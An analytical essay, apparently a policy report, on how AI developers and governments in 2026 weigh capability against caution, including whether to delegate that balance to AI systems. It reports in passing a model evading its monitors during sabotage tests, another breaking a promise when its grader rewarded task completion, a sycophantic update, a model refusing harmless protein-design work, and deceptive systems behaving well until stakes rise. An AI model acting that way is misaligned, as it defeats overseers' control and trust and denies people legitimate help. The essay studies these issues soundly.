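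Then, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It did so under pressure from the administration, although the review process was still formally voluntary. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis under which these actions amount to licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the administration reportedly finalized its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

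There is a case for letting officials act before they have complete rules, because if a jailbreak really did give attackers a dangerous new ability, waiting months for an agreed test could do great harm. But the government didn't state how much harm it feared, how likely it thought the harm was, or what had changed by July 1. Anthropic found that weaker models could discover the same flaws. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the withdrawal prevented an attack or needlessly kept a useful model from people for 19 days. Stratfor warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, risks the government would also have needed to weigh.

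### Outside evaluators and doubts among staff

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

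Better access for outside evaluators could correct one of the main weaknesses of company frameworks, which is that the people judging the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model. A METR employee who sees a worrying test result can ask for the underlying data instead of relying on a published summary. But METR can only publish its findings, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can give orders. The company's leaders still decide whether to release the model.

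Timing also limits what reviewers can achieve. When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report, the chief executive approves the report before the board receives it. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict can appear up to 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

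Employees are another check. Anthropic must give each risk report, without redactions, to at least 200 of them, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many people at both companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. The article doesn't measure how common each view is. Employees can be wrong about risk in either direction, but they know about models that outsiders haven't seen.

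Some employees have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that this does not make a model safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view, because OpenAI's model caused harm during testing, before any decision to release it.

### How these decisions differ from drug approval

A drug company has to convince the FDA before it can start selling a drug, while an AI developer mainly has to convince its own leadership. The June order most resembles the 1938 drug law, which let a company start selling if the FDA didn't object in time. But the AI review is voluntary, and even the 1938 law required companies to submit their evidence.

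Some of OpenAI's internal rules put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical because it couldn't rule this out, and staff must pause a suspicious activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. But these rules bind OpenAI only as long as its leaders keep them.

Errors are also harder to count afterwards for AI than for drugs. Carpenter's team had hundreds of approved drugs to compare, but only a few frontier models are released each year, and each differs from the last. Incident reports under the state laws will reveal some false approvals. But companies have to report critical incidents, so the reports won't show how many researchers lost useful help or how many companies left flaws unfixed because a model refused to look for them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on blocked requests and refusals, but no one has to count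 the harm from withholding a model, and the FDA's critics made the same complaint about drugs.

AI companies can reverse a mistaken release quickly if they kept the model on their own computers. Anthropic withdrew two models on the day the government acted, whereas the FDA needed four years to withdraw Makena after its confirmatory trial failed. This makes a limited first release more attractive, since a company can learn from a small group of users and stop if something goes wrong. But shutting down a model doesn't repair computer systems already attacked with its help, and a fast withdrawal is useful only if someone notices the problem. Astra's ability to evade its monitors in tests is therefore a reason for more caution before release, even though OpenAI could switch the model off within hours.

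## Arguments for and against delegating the balance to an AI system

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets an AI system approve a release, but both expect AI to do more of the work behind these decisions. The optimizers in Safe RLHF and the robot experiments only adjusted a penalty weight to meet a limit that people had set. An AI system that decided the balance between capability and caution would choose the limit itself, and perhaps the harm measure too.

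The basic argument for letting it do so has two premises.

- Premise 1: Whoever would strike the balance with the least total harm, counting both false approvals and false rejections, should strike it.
- Premise 2: An AI system would strike it with less total harm than people would.
- Conclusion: An AI system should strike the balance.

### Would an AI system make fewer mistakes?

An AI system may be able to predict the trade-off curve between performance and safety better than people can. Spoor and colleagues needed 2,000 training runs to draw the curves for eight simple robot tasks. A system that had analyzed many earlier runs might predict a curve without repeating them, and could show a developer how much a stricter limit would reduce performance. But people would still need to judge whether the extra safety is worth the loss. The system could report the curve and leave people to choose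 a point on it.

Speed is a better reason to delegate, because harm can build up while people deliberate. The FDA took four years to withdraw Makena after the drug's confirmatory trial failed, while classifiers can stop one of GPT-6 Astra's tasks without waiting for a person. But a mistaken release can be harder to undo than a mistaken stop, so a developer could let an AI system add caution immediately but require a person's approval to reduce it. This would cause more false rejections unless someone reviewed the stops promptly, just as unfinished reviews kept drugs off the market after 1962.

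An AI system could also apply one standard to every case. At the FDA, the fate of new heart drugs once depended on which official was in charge. But language models are inconsistent too. OpenAI's o3, for example, could answer or refuse the same dangerous question depending on its wording. A single system can also repeat one mistake in every decision, as the robots' faulty checker did when it passed hundreds of failed attempts. A published formula like Montazerhodjat and Lo's would be consistent and still let people decide how bad each error is.

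An AI system also has no career to protect, so it needn't share officials' fear of being blamed for visible victims. But its developers may pass that fear on. If dangerous answers damage a company more than needless refusals do, its staff have a reason to make the model overcautious. Claude Opus 4.7 had no career to protect, yet it refused most of the harmless protein-design tasks.

The argument against delegation is that training rewards only measured results, so if a trained system gives up unmeasured benefits to improve its scores, it will also accept harms that nobody thought to measure. The GPT-4o update fits this argument, since the training signals included user approval but had no measure of flattery. But people approved that update even though testers had told them that the model felt slightly off. Unlike a numerical optimizer, a language model acting as judge could also have read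 the testers' comments. It might still have dismissed them, especially if it had learned from the company's past decisions.

An AI system trained for performance may also gain from a lax limit, because a looser limit lets it get more of what its training rewarded. Nobody should set a limit that they benefit from loosening. The concern is not just theoretical, since the late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of tests when its grader rewarded finishing the task. Separating the system that proposes a change from the one that judges it reduces the problem. Human judges can also have a stake, since the executives who approve releases profit from them.

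Mistakes do more damage if people can't correct them later. People can overrule an AI system only if they can tell it is wrong and still have the power to act, and long reliance on it could weaken both. In 1974 the FDA withdrew its claim that Americans were missing no significant drugs, partly because its own staff and outside critics still understood the evidence. If a company let an AI system choose the tests and weigh the results for ten years, it might no longer employ anyone who could do that work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

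### Why fewer mistakes may not be enough

Even an AI system that made fewer mistakes might be the wrong one to decide. Congress can question an FDA commissioner, and a court can make a company pay for the harm it caused, but nobody can hold an AI system to account in either way. If people are entitled to an answer from whoever decides how much risk they bear, an AI system shouldn't decide. Making executives legally responsible for whatever their AI system approves would partly meet this objection. But they would then have to either check its reasoning, which would lose much of the speed gained by delegating, or answer for choices they didn't understand.

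The idea of "least total harm" also depends on a value judgment. An AI system can't add up the harm from false approvals and false rejections without a ratio for how bad one is relative to the other. If people supply that ratio, they have already decided most of the balance. If they don't, the system will use whatever ratio its training happened to produce, which the people who trained it may never have considered.

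### An AI whose aims are unknown

*Friend or Foe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026), studies how much to delegate to an AI system when the developer doesn't know whether it shares their aims. In the model, a designer sets how many patients get a risky treatment, and the AI picks which ones. Each treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps them and −1 if it harms them, and each untreated patient counts as 0. An aligned AI tries to maximize the total, while a misaligned one tries to minimize it.

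In their example, four-ninths of patients would benefit from treatment, so among 900 patients it would help 400 and harm 500. Without an AI, the designer does best to treat nobody, since treating everyone would give a total of −100. If an AI with full information treats 400 patients, the total is +400 if it is aligned and picks those who benefit, or −400 if it is misaligned and picks those who are harmed. If the designer lets it treat only 100, the total is +100 or −100. A cap on the number of treatments reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so it doesn't make delegation a better bet.

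The designer can get a better bet by restricting the AI's information. Suppose the designer removes details that would identify the patients most likely to be harmed, so that any group the AI can pick out has at least a chance *L* of benefiting. In the best case, the AI finds *n* patients who all benefit, while the rest benefit at the rate *L*. The total who benefit must still be 400, so

*n* + *L*(900 − *n*) = 400, which gives *n* = (400 − 900*L*)/(1 − *L*)

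With *L* at one-third, the AI treats 150 patients. An aligned AI scores +150. The worst a misaligned AI can do is choose 150 patients of whom only a third benefit, which scores −50 (50 successes minus 100 failures). The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. The table gives results for other values of *L*. Its last column is a weighted average for a designer who gives the worst case five-eighths of the weight.

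| Minimum chance of benefit, *L* | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| 1/4 | 233 | +233 | −117 | +15 |
| 1/3 | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |
| 2/5 | 67 | +67 | −13 | +17 |
| 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These points lie on the frontier between best-case and worst-case results. Starting from no delegation, accepting the first 13 units of possible loss adds 67 units of possible gain, while accepting the last 283 adds only 167. This designer does best with *L* at one-third. A designer who gave the worst case more than nine-tenths of the weight would do best to ignore the AI and treat nobody. People have to choose that weight before they know whether to trust the AI, because a misaligned AI would recommend ignoring the worst case.

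The restriction works because an aligned AI needs information that identifies who will clearly benefit, while a misaligned one needs information that identifies who will clearly be harmed. For groups in which most patients benefit, the advice reverses, because the AI is then useful for identifying the few whom doctors shouldn't treat. Fudenberg and Liang also show that a cautious designer should use the AI only where the usual success rate is close to 50%. If the success rates in three age groups are 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, a designer who becomes more cautious stops using the AI first in the third group, then in the second, and last in the first. If failure does more harm than success does good, the 50% threshold rises.

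The model assumes that the designer knows the success rate in each group and can construct data that reveals exactly the right amount. A capable AI might work out the missing details from the data it still has. The model also assumes that the AI is either entirely aligned or entirely opposed, and that the designer can't learn from its earlier choices. A company deciding whether to release a frontier AI system has no comparable success rate. The model is more useful for frequent decisions with countable results, such as which verified customers should get access with fewer safeguards.

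### Delegating one kind of decision or every kind

Most people who make decisions for others are neither perfectly loyal nor hostile. A financial adviser charges fees that clients would rather not pay, but many clients still do better with one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) works out when delegating to such an agent is worthwhile. It assumes that the person delegating and the agent both have consistent beliefs and values, update their beliefs correctly, and choose whatever has the highest expected value. The person may be unsure of the agent's beliefs and values, but the agent knows its own.

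If Alice and the agent have the same values, it is rational for her to let it make any decision at all only if she totally trusts its estimates. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect at least *t* too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. For any two acts, the agent must prefer whichever one Alice would prefer after learning exactly what it believes and wants. Roughly, if they still disagreed about even one pair of acts, those could turn out to be the only options, and the agent would pick the one Alice thought worse. The full proof also needs some technical assumptions about which acts are available.

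Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or walk away with nothing. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and averages 2.00. She could instead delegate to Bob, who can rule out one of the two wrong values before he decides. If he shared Alice's values, this would raise her average to 2.33. But he overvalues the contents by 4 points half the time and undervalues them by 3 the other half. Delegating to him would give Alice an average of 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If he undervalued the contents by 1 point instead of 3, her average would be 2.17 and she should delegate, even though his values would still differ from hers.

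An agent may also have better options than the person delegating. In another example, Alice gets one of three boxes at random and averages 0.67. Bob has the same information and values, but his five possible boxes include two that never lose money, and he averages 1.90. Alice would gain by delegating to Bob even if he kept 1.00 of each payoff. But an AI system with more possible actions may also have more ways to do serious harm, which can make delegation worse.

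Letting an optimizer set the penalty weight in Safe RLHF is a narrow delegation, because people know what it is deciding and can measure the harm afterwards. Letting an AI system also control the limit, the harm measure and its own later training would be close to delegating everything, which requires near-perfect alignment. Herrmann and colleagues assume an AI system with consistent beliefs and values, and they admit that real systems don't have them. They argue that this makes delegation harder to justify, since broad delegation is already difficult with an agent that reasons perfectly.

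### What a developer under pressure would ask for

An AI system would probably take its instructions from a developer, so how developers trade safety against usefulness also matters. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can either find precautions that sacrifice less usefulness, which improves the trade-off curve, or persuade the developer to give up more.

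This model fits what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer", who takes the risks seriously but has a dangerous competitor close behind. Such a developer chooses the precautions that remove the most risk for each unit of usefulness lost. The model also applies when the developer cares less about the risks but safety-minded employees can threaten to quit. In that case, the developer agrees to give up a certain amount of usefulness, and the employees choose which precautions to take within that limit.

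Pressure from people with different beliefs can distort the choice. Suppose two precautions each reduce a model's usefulness by 2%. One lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points but is hard to explain, and the other lowers it by 1 point but sounds impressive at a public hearing. A rushed but reasonable developer picks the first, while a developer who mainly wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff may pick the second. An AI system told to keep those groups satisfied would presumably do the same, and more efficiently.

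A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in theory restore the incentive to choose the balance well. Redwood Research doubts that governments will adopt a limit that works, because it expects the real risk to be around 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find intolerable. Companies would then be more likely to produce inaccurate risk assessments than to persuade a government to accept a limit that high. If so, the main dispute would be over the harm measure, and an AI system that wrote the assessments would strongly influence that measure.

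Competition also pushes developers towards capability, because almost every precaution slows an AI system down or restricts what it can do. Testing takes time, human review delays actions, and a ban on internet access rules out some tasks. Among many developers, some will be ambitious, optimistic or close to bankruptcy, and they will choose more capability and less safety. Insurance can't fully correct this, because a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to make a claim. So as long as each developer can adjust the balance, at least one is likely to set it dangerously far towards capability.

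Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its earlier commitment to pause fits this argument. But competition doesn't always prevent a pause. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The argument also doesn't justify rejecting every safety method that reduces capability, since very few methods would remain. It supports precautions that reduce capability less, along with settings that outsiders can check so that a common rule is enforceable. Delegating the balance to an AI system would not remove the competitive pressure, because a company afraid of falling behind could replace a cautious system with a less cautious one.

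### Slowing down and its costs

Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that rivals don't always have a reason to race. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, rushing too is the better choice, since 50% is better than 60%. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth the advantage of winning. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so being certain that the rival will race can cause a race. Carlsmith accepts that a country that doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever anyone else does.

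The basic case for slowing down is that safety research takes time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the growth of capability so that risk prevention can keep up. But if safe superintelligence would save lives, more people die while it is delayed. Carlsmith uses a background death rate of 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI destroys civilization. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both. If we count only people alive today, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If we count only civilization's survival, the threshold is 0.1 points.

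A year that cut the risk from 20% to 17% would pass both tests, while one that cut it from 2.0% to 1.8% would pass only the second. An AI system might be better than people at estimating how fast the risk was falling. But the answer in the 2.0% case depends on how much future generations count, which no estimate of the risk can settle.

Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would probably be worthwhile in a world that could coordinate well. In the real world, he worries most that enforcing an international slowdown could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or let authoritarian governments catch up. A badly designed slowdown could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. He still wants governments to build the ability to slow down, even if they later decide not to use it.

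### Handing over in stages

Some AI safety researchers expect people will eventually have to defer to AI systems, and propose doing so in stages. A company a few months ahead of its competitors would train its models to a chosen level of capability and stop. It would then test whether the models were secretly working against it and, if they passed, let them make most research and strategy decisions without waiting for people to check each one.

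Supporters of this plan would give up so much checking because they expect to have too little time for it. Suppose the company needs 25 years of research to make powerful AI safe, and a rival will build dangerous AI in three months. The work must then go 100 times faster than people could do it. If human checking limits the speedup to 10 times, the company will fail however well its AI systems behave. They would also hand over to a weaker model early instead of a stronger one later, because a weaker model is less able to hide bad aims and leaves more time for testing.

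The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses. If the work had to go only 10 times faster, people could keep checking it. The plan also assumes that the leading company is responsible and that its tests can detect a deceptive model. When researchers asked Astra to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. That supports handing over to a weaker model instead of a stronger one, but it is also a reason to doubt the tests that any handover would depend on. Because the models would make most decisions with little checking, Herrmann and colleagues' condition of near-perfect alignment would apply to them.

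A slower alternative is to delegate one kind of decision at a time and extend the AI system's authority as its record improves. This would let people reverse more decisions. But a good record on small, frequent decisions is weak evidence of how the system would handle rare, important ones, and a deceptive system would have a strong incentive to behave well until the stakes were high.

### The dispute of November 2026

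Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about delegation in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. According to Mills, Amodei and others reason that it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once AI had proved better at tasks such as curing diseases and preventing disasters. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

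Supporters of delegation compare superintelligence to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. This test works for driving because crashes are frequent, people agree on how to count them, and a driver can take back the wheel. But crash statistics can show only whether an AI system drives more safely than a person at a given speed, not whether the speed limit should be 50 or 70 miles per hour.

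Executives at other companies had spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

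Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". According to Castro, Altman had described a gradual handover the same way. Amodei said he had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

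Those remarks are consistent with his denial if he meant tasks such as braking a car, not policies such as how many road deaths to accept. But the two can overlap. An AI system that assigns a hospital's last intensive-care beds is completing a task and also deciding whose life takes priority. The same would be true of one that approved drugs or AI models.

Commercial rivalry makes the dispute harder to interpret. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused other executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control without making different products. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), OpenAI's Dean Ball had argued in October that much of the industry expects AI to take over from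 people "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. That would explain how employees could predict a handover while their chief executives opposed one.

On November 30, both companies proposed restraints. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and leaves society to decide how far AI should surpass them. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Scrivens used for GPT-2. Perplexity is convenient but risky to rely on, because further training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to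 a company that exceeded a limit.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. It would add only 84 days over six more generations of Claude, a number he assumes for the sake of argument. Amodei himself describes the wait as a small first step and an experiment. Even if it is too short, people chose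 it, and outsiders can understand and criticize it.

Castro reports that recent polling found broad public support for greater oversight of AI. But someone who wants more oversight could prefer that Congress, an expert agency or an international body set the limit, and could still be happy for an AI system to help enforce it.
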